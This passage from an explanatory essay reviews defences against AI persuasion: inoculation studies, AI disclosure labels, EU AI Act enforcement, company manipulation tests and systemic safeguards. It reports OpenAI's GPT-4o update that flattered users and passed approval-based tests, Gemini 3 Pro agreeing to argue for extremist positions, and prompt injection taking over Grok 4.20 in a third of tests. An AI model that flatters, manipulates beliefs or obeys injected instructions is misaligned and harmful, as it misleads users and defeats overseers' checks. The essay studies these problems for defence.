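Psychologists have tried to strengthen these defences through training. The best-studied method is *inoculation*, which William McGuire proposed in 1961 by analogy with vaccines. The trainer warns people that someone will try to mislead them, shows them a weakened example of the attempt and explains what is wrong with it.

For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five videos, each about 90 seconds long. Each video used harmless, funny examples to teach viewers to recognise one technique: emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies, scapegoating or personal attacks. Participants watched either one of these videos or an unrelated one, then rated ten social media posts, some of which used the technique.

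The videos improved viewers' ability to tell manipulative posts from neutral ones by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations (d). At the top of this range, a randomly chosen viewer would do better than a randomly chosen non-viewer about 68% of the time. The gains were smaller for judging which posts were trustworthy (0.10 to 0.32) and for deciding which to share (0.10 to 0.22), and the smallest of these could be due to chance.

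Roozenbeek and colleagues then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube and asked some viewers a single test question within a day. These viewers did slightly better than people who had not seen the videos. The difference (h = 0.09) equals about 4 or 5 percentage points if roughly half of people answer correctly. It fell just short of 0.10, the smallest effect of interest the researchers had set in advance.

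Recognising a manipulation technique in a test doesn't guarantee better judgement elsewhere. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 7,286 participants in which inoculation against emotional manipulation helped people identify it, but didn't help them tell true from false unless the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) tested whether people who had learned about emotional manipulation would use the lesson unprompted in a social media feed, and their title reports "limited effectiveness". McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023) found better results on another simulated platform in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, where inoculation reduced engagement with real misinformation posts more than "false" tags did.

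### How fast the protection fades

Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, followed 11,759 people in five experiments. They tested a written message about one false claim on climate change, a game called *Bad News* in which players spread misinformation themselves, and a video about emotional language. Some participants received a booster after eight or nine days. The effects, again in standard deviations, were:

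| Training | Straight afterwards | After 8–9 days | After 29 days, no booster | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written message | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (could be chance) | Not detectable | Not detectable |
| Video | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The written message lost about half its effect in the first eight days and about a quarter of what remained in the next three weeks, much as people forget other things they have read. Repeating it seemed to help, although the difference between one dose and two could be due to chance (p = 0.085).

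The 0.44 came from a booster video that explained again how to spot emotional manipulation. A booster that only reminded viewers of the threat produced 0.26, hardly more than no booster. How much people remembered of the training also predicted their resistance better than how motivated they felt. Similarly, *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory* reports that its five-day game worked by increasing players' persuasion knowledge, not their sense of threat, and that the gain had disappeared by the follow-up.

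Maertens and colleagues warn against taking the vaccine analogy too far, because psychological inoculation protects less than a vaccine and wears off sooner.

### Better judgement or more suspicion?

Someone can catch more falsehoods either by getting better at telling true from false or by doubting everything more. Suppose a person reads 100 news items, of which 10 are false. Training could change that person's judgements in two ways:

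| | False items rejected (of 10) | True items rejected (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6 | 9 |
| After training that only adds suspicion | 7.5 | 18 |
| After training that sharpens judgement | 7.5 | 9 |

A study that tested only false items would make the two kinds of training look equally good. But the suspicious reader rejects nine more true items to catch one or two more false ones. Similarly, a bird that becomes quicker to throw out odd eggs, without getting better at recognising them, throws out more of its own.

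Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five earlier studies of *Bad News* and a similar game. Their method measures the ability to tell true news from false separately from a general tendency to rate news as false. Where the true and false items were comparable, the games made players rate all news as more false and did not improve their ability to tell the difference.

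Other measures against misinformation have the same drawback. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. In the United States, the measures that worked reduced belief in false claims by roughly 0.16 to 0.43 standard deviations, and most of them also reduced belief in true claims, by roughly 0.15 to 0.19. Both effects had disappeared a week later. Critics of inoculation sometimes cite these results, but the study didn't test inoculation.

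Defenders of inoculation have replied with more data. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news without making them more suspicious overall. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, which pooled 42 studies, found that inoculated people believed misinformation less (d = −0.36) and real information slightly more (d = 0.20). The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, suggests that some of the added suspicion may come from study design, for instance when studies show people more false items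 than true ones.

In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford finds the 33 experiments persuasive but notes that they all come from the research group that promotes inoculation. If the experiments share a flaw, such as false items that are unrealistically easy to spot, running more of them won't correct it.

An independent test of *Bad News* supports his caution. An earlier study of 1,002 Indian participants found a clear improvement in judgement (d = 0.45), but everyone judged the same set of headlines before the game and the same second set afterwards, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, swapped the two sets for half of their 150 Indian participants and found no detectable change in judgement (d = 0.04) or suspicion (d = 0.10). In the other studies of the game that they list, gains in judgement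 were 0.2 or less, and increases in suspicion were usually larger. The game therefore probably improves judgement only slightly, and the case for videos needs confirmation from other laboratories.

### Telling people about the AI

Most of this research used posts and headlines rather than interactive conversations. Lawmakers have favoured a simpler measure against AI influence, labelling machine-written text. The European Union's AI Act requires such labels for some content.

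In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing. About 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it. The messages moved people's views by 9.7 points out of 100 on average, and the AI label changed this by 0.1 points compared with no label. The 95% range runs from −1.7 to 2.0, so the label could have removed at most about a fifth of the effect. Calling the model an expert may have made the label more flattering than a plain one. Earlier studies had different results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes one in which people found arguments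 less persuasive when the label named an AI instead of a human expert.

Telling people that an AI is trying to persuade them reduces its influence much more than telling them only that it is an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot moved participants' views by about 13 points, and a notice that it was an AI made no difference. When the notice also disclosed that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, the shift fell to 6.3 points. These participants argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. They also thought less of the campaign behind the chatbot, which gives campaigns a reason not to disclose their purpose voluntarily.

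A warning can work without the persuader's cooperation. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans each discussed a political topic with a model instructed to change their mind. Before the conversation, some participants read a short paragraph explaining that such models can be "prompted" to persuade and may present only one side of an issue. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy. In the second, Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions, and some participants also learned which side it would take.

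Across the two experiments, the warning reduced the change in people's views by 48% (range 37% to 60%). Knowing which side the AI would take had no detectable additional effect. Measured in points, the reduction was about 2.1 on a 100-point scale, a quarter of the average 8.4-point change without a warning. This is lower than 48% probably because the two averages give different weights to the experiments and their topics. The study is a preprint, and participants who had just read a warning may have guessed that the researchers hoped they would resist.

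The warning didn't detectably reduce general trust in AI. But the experiments didn't test whether warned people also resist an AI that is right, such as a chatbot that talks someone out of a conspiracy theory. Orchinik and Rand say future work should test this.

Disclosure doesn't always help. The "Sponsored" label and briefing in the shopping experiment barely reduced the chatbot's effect, perhaps because the shoppers wanted a recommendation and the chatbot was the easiest way to get one. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), researchers told participants halfway through the session that the chatbot had been adapting to signals from their bodies. Participants then rated it as less persuasive, but their views kept shifting as before. Everyone was told at the same point, so tiredness or practice could also explain the lower ratings. The result still shows why researchers need to measure changes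 in opinion rather than rely on people's ratings of how persuasive a chatbot is.

Warnings may stop helping when people see them repeatedly. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which presents an interface for exposing manipulative tactics by language models, cites work by Anderson and colleagues (2016) on how the brain gets used to computer security warnings. Flagging a tactic only when the chatbot uses it might avoid this problem, but *AI Watchdog* treats the best time to intervene as an open question. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes a more demanding approach, teaching people about AI by letting them experience its failures. Given Orchinik and Rand's result, such courses would have to do better than one paragraph of text.

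### Do people get used to AI persuasion?

People might also become harder to persuade just by talking to chatbots more often. The closest evidence is about how much people like chatbots rather than how easily chatbots persuade them. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people at first enjoyed chatbots that tried to build a relationship with them, but the appeal faded over a month. The appeal of emotional conversations faded too. Averaged over the month, people found these conversations no more engaging than political ones and rated them 4.3 points less helpful.

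People who get bored with a chatbot may talk to it less, which would limit its influence. But the most persuasive chatbots persuade by presenting many facts, and people in this study didn't tire of a chatbot's usefulness as they did of its warmth. So boredom may protect people from a charming chatbot more than from an informative one.

*Talk2AI* (2026) comes closer to the question. It is a data set of persuasive conversations that 770 Italian adults had with AI in four waves, with measures of persuasion after each. Comparing the waves could show whether later conversations moved people less. But a decline might not show resistance, because the people who are easiest to persuade may already have changed their minds by the fourth wave. A cleaner test would compare experienced participants with newcomers on a topic that neither group had discussed with an AI. Nobody seems to have published such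 a comparison.

### Defences that don't depend on the tactic

Inoculating people against a technique protects them from more than inoculating them against a specific claim, but a persuader can change either one. The five videos would do little against the most persuasive models in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which relied on facts and didn't need scapegoats or false dichotomies. Psychologists could make a video about people who overwhelm an opponent with claims, but a developer could retrain the model within weeks, while the public would need the new lesson and then boosters. A warning about the AI's purpose lasts longer, because it applies whatever claims or techniques the AI uses.

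Some defences, such as waiting before acting on a conversation, don't require people to recognise manipulation. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, only about 40% of a conversation's effect lasted a month, so someone who talks to a persuasive AI today and decides next month should feel less than half of the effect, whichever tactic the AI used. But waiting also weakens good advice, and it fails if the AI can talk to the person again just before the decision. The protection training gives can also fade about as fast as the persuasion it is meant to prevent, since the written inoculation kept about 38% of its effect after 29 days.

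Another defence is to ask someone else. A friend or a doctor doesn't share the chatbot's instructions, and can raise points it left out. But people have to seek the advice, and half the participants in the Penn State experiment didn't check the chatbot's claims even when they could. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports that seeking advice from an AI can affect how willing people say they are to ask other people. If it makes them less willing, heavy use of chatbots would weaken this defence in the people who most need it.

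People can also limit their exposure. In the earlier calculation, one persuasive conversation a month kept a person's view between 8.6 and 21.5 points from where it started. With one conversation every three months, only about 6% of the effect would remain by the next one (40% of 40% of 40%), and the view would stay between 0.9 and 13.8 points from where it started. The average shift would fall from about 14 points to about 5. The benefit would be somewhat smaller in practice, because the real effect fades more slowly after the first month than in this calculation.

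No experiment seems to have assigned people to wait before deciding, consult someone or limit their conversations, and then measured how much a persuasive AI influenced them. The evidence for these defences comes from studies of how persuasion fades and how rarely it reaches people. Each defence also makes chatbots less useful, so people are more likely to keep to a narrow rule, such as not settling a vote or a large purchase on the day they discuss it with an AI, than to a general one.

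## Can institutions keep up with influence that adapts faster than they do?

Institutions can help people who would never keep to such a rule by themselves. A company can withdraw a misleading chatbot, and a legislature can ban one, even when its users have noticed nothing wrong. But developers can change a model about once a month, and institutions differ enormously in how quickly they respond:

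| Response | From | To | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union's ban on manipulative AI | Proposal, 21 April 2021 | Ban applies, 2 February 2025 | 45 months |
| The same ban | Political agreement, December 2023 | Ban applies, 2 February 2025 | 14 months |
| EU ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent | Political agreement, 7 May 2026 | Ban applies, 2 December 2026 | 7 months |
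| OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering version of GPT-4o | Release begins, 24 April 2025 | Old version back in place, about 29 April 2025 | 5 days |

By the earlier formula for response lag, a defence that takes 45 months to prepare is 45 versions late against a model that changes monthly. But the comparison with OpenAI is harsh, because OpenAI only had to restore its own earlier model, while the ban needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the EU's governments. The Commission, which drafts EU laws, was also trying to get ahead of the problem when it proposed the ban 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. Legislators can act on a forecast, whereas natural selection can only by accident prepare hosts for a parasite they have never met.

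The forecast was incomplete because the 2021 proposal covered only subliminal techniques. Legislators added manipulative and deceptive ones during the negotiations. When the ban began to apply, ChatGPT had been in public use for 26 months. The European Commission published guidance on how to interpret the ban two days later (*Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025). The ban on sexual images took half as long to go from agreement to application, probably because it amended an existing law and had a much narrower subject.

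### What a regulator has to prove

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. As the law firm DLA Piper (2025) sets out, three further conditions have to hold:

- The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour.
- It appreciably impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made.
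- It is reasonably likely to cause that person or someone else significant harm.

None of these conditions is specific to a particular technology or tactic, so the ban doesn't go out of date when a developer retrains a model. A warning about a chatbot's purpose has the same advantage. But a regulator has to prove the effect in each case.

The shopping experiment shows how hard that could be. By its figures, about 60% of the people who chose a sponsored product with the persuasive chatbot would have chosen something else if they had used the search page, but nobody can identify them. The wording that Inside Privacy quotes also covers distorting the behaviour of a group, so a regulator might be able to rely on statistics like these. Significant harm would be harder to show, because the sponsored products were no worse than the others on average.

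Lawyers also read the Commission's guidelines differently on intent. DLA Piper reads the draft as requiring no human intent to deceive. Privacy World (2025) reads the guidelines as banning purposefully manipulative techniques only if the system's provider, or an organisation using it, intends significant harm. The two readings may concern different techniques, one deceiving people and the other exploiting their psychological weaknesses. If Privacy World is right, a chatbot that manipulates people only because its training happened to reward manipulation would escape this part of the ban. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the guidelines are not binding, so the courts may have to decide.

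According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the guidelines treat AI companions designed to engage their users as unlikely to cause significant harm, provided they don't use manipulative or deceptive practices. The ban would be hard to apply to a political chatbot that persuades people with a large number of mostly accurate claims.

A breach of Article 5 can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. No fine or formal case under the manipulation ban seems to have become public by early December 2026, 22 months after the ban began to apply. The ban may be deterring companies, or regulators may be investigating quietly, but neither would leave much evidence.

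Regulators have moved faster with developers of general-purpose models. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission gained the power to evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine their developers on 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first formal requests for information to 29 August. One set covered safety, security and independent evaluations. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered training data and copyright. In Mondaq's account, neither set singled out manipulation.

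Another part of the Act is much easier to enforce. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* explains that since August 2026 chatbots have had to disclose that users are dealing with AI, which an official can check in a minute. But in the disclosure experiment, such a notice made no difference by itself, while one that also disclosed the intent to persuade roughly halved the chatbot's effect. If a rule required chatbots to disclose their purpose, an official could check almost as easily whether the notice stated one, but it would be harder to check whether that was what the operator actually wanted.

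### What OpenAI's tests missed

OpenAI acted quickly to fix a GPT-4o update that made the model too flattering, but only after releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and spent the next two days monitoring how people used it and what they said about it. The problem was clear by Sunday, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

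In OpenAI's tests before release, the update generally scored well on prepared questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement), but none of the tests measured it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impression against the positive results and released the update.

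The trial with users was unlikely to catch this fault because it measured users' approval, and training had rewarded the model partly for the same thing. A model that learns to win approval by flattery will do well in both training and the trial. The expert testers used a different standard, which is probably why they noticed something.

OpenAI has since said that it will add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to block its release. Such tests can give different results for the same model. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports two. The first measures how often the model changes its answer after a user suggests a wrong one, which fell from 7% for Grok 4 to 4%. The second compares the model's answers to the same question from users with opposite beliefs. These differed substantially in 35% of pairs, compared with 36% for Grok 4. The new model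 therefore looks better on simple facts and about the same on matters of opinion, where influence is harder to check.

### What companies test for

AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe which dangers they test for and what they will do if a model reaches a certain level of danger. OpenAI and Google changed theirs in opposite directions in 2025.

An early version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked four kinds of risk, including persuasion. OpenAI removed persuasion in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published nine days before the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. The company now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new, and instantaneous or irremediable". Persuasion fits the last condition badly, because most of its measured effect fades within months. But a person can lose their savings, or a country can elect a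 government, before the effect fades.

OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, by restricting political campaigning with its tools, investigating misuse and relying on its Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave. OpenAI calls the Model Spec a target and doesn't claim its models already meet it perfectly. A researcher at RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that persuasion was no longer even among the risks OpenAI had marked for further research.

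Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for "harmful manipulation" to its own framework. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, enough to make severe harm more likely.

The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes Google's test of the model against this threshold with 610 participants. Some talked to the model, which had instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative tactics it could use. Others read flashcards with common arguments on the same topic. Google measured changes in their opinions and whether they would donate to a related cause or sign a petition. The model was more effective than the flashcards on most measures but not detectably more effective than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google reported that the results did not come near the level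 that would trigger an alert.

A study of this size could miss a modest increase. Suppose people's changes of opinion typically vary by 25 points on a 100-point scale. Even with 421 people talking to each model (the number Google gives for the persuasion condition), the comparison would reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, one update made GPT-4o 3.5 points more persuasive.

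Google's later work was much larger, with nine studies and over 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India (King, 2026, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*). The accompanying paper, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), measures separately how often a model tries to manipulate people and how well it succeeds. The model was least effective on health, and success in one subject did not predict success in another. A company that tested its model only on politics could therefore miss a problem in finance.

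Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still labelled the threshold "exploratory". It does not require costlier protection against theft of a highly manipulative model, on the grounds that the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself, though nobody has measured how strong society's defences are.

xAI tests for manipulation with a game in which its model has to trick another AI into saying a codeword within 15 turns. Grok 4.20 won 8% of the games, and xAI concluded that its persuasive abilities posed no significant risk. The game is a poor guide to persuading people. Grok 4 won only 13%, but an earlier model, Grok-3, shifted people's political views by 9.1 points in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues.

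Outsiders can test some of this themselves, and their results are sometimes less reassuring. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked models to argue for harmful positions, including on radicalisation. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never agreed on the extreme topics, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro agreed to nearly every request. Google had reported that its outside testers sent about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and found few overtly harmful responses.

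The results may not conflict, because the two groups used different prompts and asked different questions. Graders looking for overtly harmful text might pass an attempt at persuasion that is polite and well argued. Neither test measures whether the arguments work on people. Anyone who can use a released model can test what it will attempt, but only the company can see what its training rewards or how millions of conversations turn out.

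### Can automated defences match the attacker's speed?

Email spam is a long-running case of automated defence against automated persuasion. Early filters blocked messages with certain phrases, so spammers changed the wording. In 2002 the programmer Paul Graham popularised filters that learn. These filters count how often each word appears in a user's spam and in their ordinary mail, then combine the counts to estimate the probability that a new message is spam. If spammers misspell a word, the misspelling soon becomes a sign of spam. Spammers then added passages of ordinary text and put their message inside an image, and the filters changed again. Spammers still send enormous numbers of messages, but most people now see few of them.

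Spam filters keep up because users recognise spam and report it, which supplies new examples every day. People who change their minds because of a manipulative conversation have no reason to report it. The users who tried the flattering GPT-4o seemed to like it. A filter that learned from user reports would catch clumsy manipulation but miss effective manipulation.

Manipulative messages may also be much rarer than spam, which would give a filter the same false-alarm problem that hosts of rare cuckoos have. If one message in a thousand were bad, and a filter caught 99% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 1% of the good ones, about 91% of its warnings would be false, and users would soon ignore them.

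An AI assistant could do more than a filter by following a conversation, checking the claims and supplying arguments that the persuader left out. This would be useful against models that persuade by making many claims, and for people who don't check claims themselves.

Much depends on who controls the assistant. A shop that supplied one would have the same interest as the operator of the shopping chatbot, and a company that earns money from advertisers might too. A supplier has more reason to serve the user if the user pays for the assistant and can replace it without losing years of stored messages, but the supplier still decides how the assistant is trained.

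An assistant may also share the persuader's weaknesses. If two checking systems each miss 10% of manipulative messages and their mistakes are independent, only 1% get past both. If half of each system's misses come from a shared flaw, a little over 5% get past both. Two assistants built on the same model might share nearly all their flaws, so the second would catch almost nothing that the first missed.

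Attackers can also test messages all day on their own copy of a popular assistant, unlike a parasite that gets one attempt per host. If each new version of a message had a 1% chance of getting past the assistant, 300 versions would give a 95% chance that at least one did, and that version would then get past the same assistant on everyone's device.

Worse, the attacker may be able to take over the assistant. In a technique called *prompt injection*, a message contains hidden instructions that an AI system follows when it reads them. xAI reports that such attacks succeeded 33% of the time against Grok 4.20 in one standard set of tests. The sleeping-sickness parasite may similarly exploit its host's defences when it follows white blood cells into the brain. An attacker has less to gain from taking over an assistant that can warn its user but can't send money or messages.

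### Defences that don't need to be fast

Other defences work even if nobody has identified the manipulator's latest method. Institutions can directly use two of the four countermeasures that Del Giudice describes for nervous systems: restricting access and forcing the manipulator to use more resources.

Restricting access protects people much as the blood–brain barrier protects the brain. OpenAI's limits on political campaigning are one example, though they don't bind a group that runs its own copy of a freely available model. Withholding personal data would probably do less against persuasion itself, since tailoring arguments to the participant made little difference in the 2025 study. It might do more to stop a persuader from finding lonely or indebted people, which that study didn't test. Unlike the blood–brain barrier, restrictions on access can also be abused, because a government that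 decides who may contact voters can shut out its opponents.

Raising the cost of contact works best against indiscriminate messages. In 2008, researchers led by Chris Kanich infiltrated a spam network and measured its sales. Nearly 350 million emails for a pharmacy produced 28 purchases, worth about $2,700. A charge of one cent per hundred emails would have come to $35,000. But a political campaign that already spends tens of dollars per persuaded voter could easily afford this charge, which would add only a dollar per 10,000 messages. Spammers often send from hijacked computers, so the charge might fall on the computers' owners. Hosts that evolve to need more of a neurotransmitter also have to make more of it, but a government can spare ordinary senders by charging only for bulk messages.

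Several independent AI systems protect a population as a mixture of host strains does. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that one default personality could not suit them all. If five unrelated systems had each served a fifth of those people, the same fault in one system would have reached at most 100 million. The systems would have to be trained differently, because five companies that all rewarded users' approval might all produce flatterers. Mutation and sex make hosts diverse without anyone planning it, but people tend to gather on whichever system is most convenient, so keeping several in use may take deliberate effort from competition authorities, schools and large employers.

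Slowing releases means defenders don't have to adapt as fast, and fewer people encounter a fault before someone notices it. If OpenAI had given the update to 1% of its weekly users for the first five days, it would have reached about 5 million people. A slower release helps only if someone uses the time to look for faults. OpenAI did try the update on a small group first, but it drew the wrong conclusion because it measured approval.

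Unlike hosts and parasites, governments and companies can negotiate a slower pace of change. But each company has a reason to wait for the others to act first. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as it says so publicly and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. According to Google's framework, some protections do much less good unless the whole industry adopts them.

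Giving people time to reverse a decision resembles tolerance, because it reduces the damage after the influence has worked. EU consumers can already cancel most online purchases within 14 days. If a persuasive conversation's effect on shoppers shrank by the same proportion each day and 40% of it remained after a month, about 65% would remain after 14 days. Many buyers would still want the product when their right to cancel expired, so a month would protect them better. Voters can't take back a vote, so in elections the delay has to come before people vote.

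Cancelling a sale is only partly like tolerance, because it takes away what the seller gained, whereas a tolerant host doesn't harm its parasite. Sellers therefore have a reason to make cancelling difficult or to persuade the buyer again during the two weeks, and someone has to enforce the rule.

### Copying and capture

Institutions can copy each other's defences, which is probably the best reason for optimism. A gene that saved male butterflies took more than a century to reach Samoa, while a regulator can adopt another country's rule as soon as its legislature agrees. Google has published the materials for its manipulation studies, so any laboratory can repeat them. Companies can also change their models quickly once outsiders publish an embarrassing result. In August 2025, Kowal and colleagues found that even the most cautious model they tested attempted persuasion in about a quarter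 of the clearly harmful cases. Six months later, the rates for the new models from OpenAI and Anthropic were close to zero.

Copying can also spread weak defences. The codeword game that xAI relies on came from OpenAI, which has since stopped tracking persuasion in its framework. Gemini 3 Pro's results show that two companies can improve without a third following them.

Institutions can also fall under the influence of those they are supposed to restrain, which economists call *regulatory capture*. A company can weaken its regulator by hiring its staff and lobbying for weaker rules, much as some parasites suppress the immune system that would kill them. Companies also choose their own tests, set their own thresholds and know more about their models than any official. Officials who use a chatbot to summarise evidence or draft rules are also exposed to its influence.

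Institutions are therefore likely to do best against crude influence that people notice and complain about, such as GPT-4o's flattery. A small, steady push would be harder to catch. The quiet chatbot in Kalla's experiment moved opinion by about one percentage point, though the true effect may be zero. Among 500 million users, a one-point shift would be 5 million people, few of whom would have anything to complain about.

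Researchers would need about 39,000 people in each of two groups to detect a difference that small reliably. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run that comparison easily, while outside researchers would have to recruit and pay every participant. The EU's AI Office oversees chatbots that companies build on their own models, and it can already ask those companies for information. If it asked them to measure shifts in their users' opinions and publish the results, it could look for slow influence without guessing which technique the next model will use.
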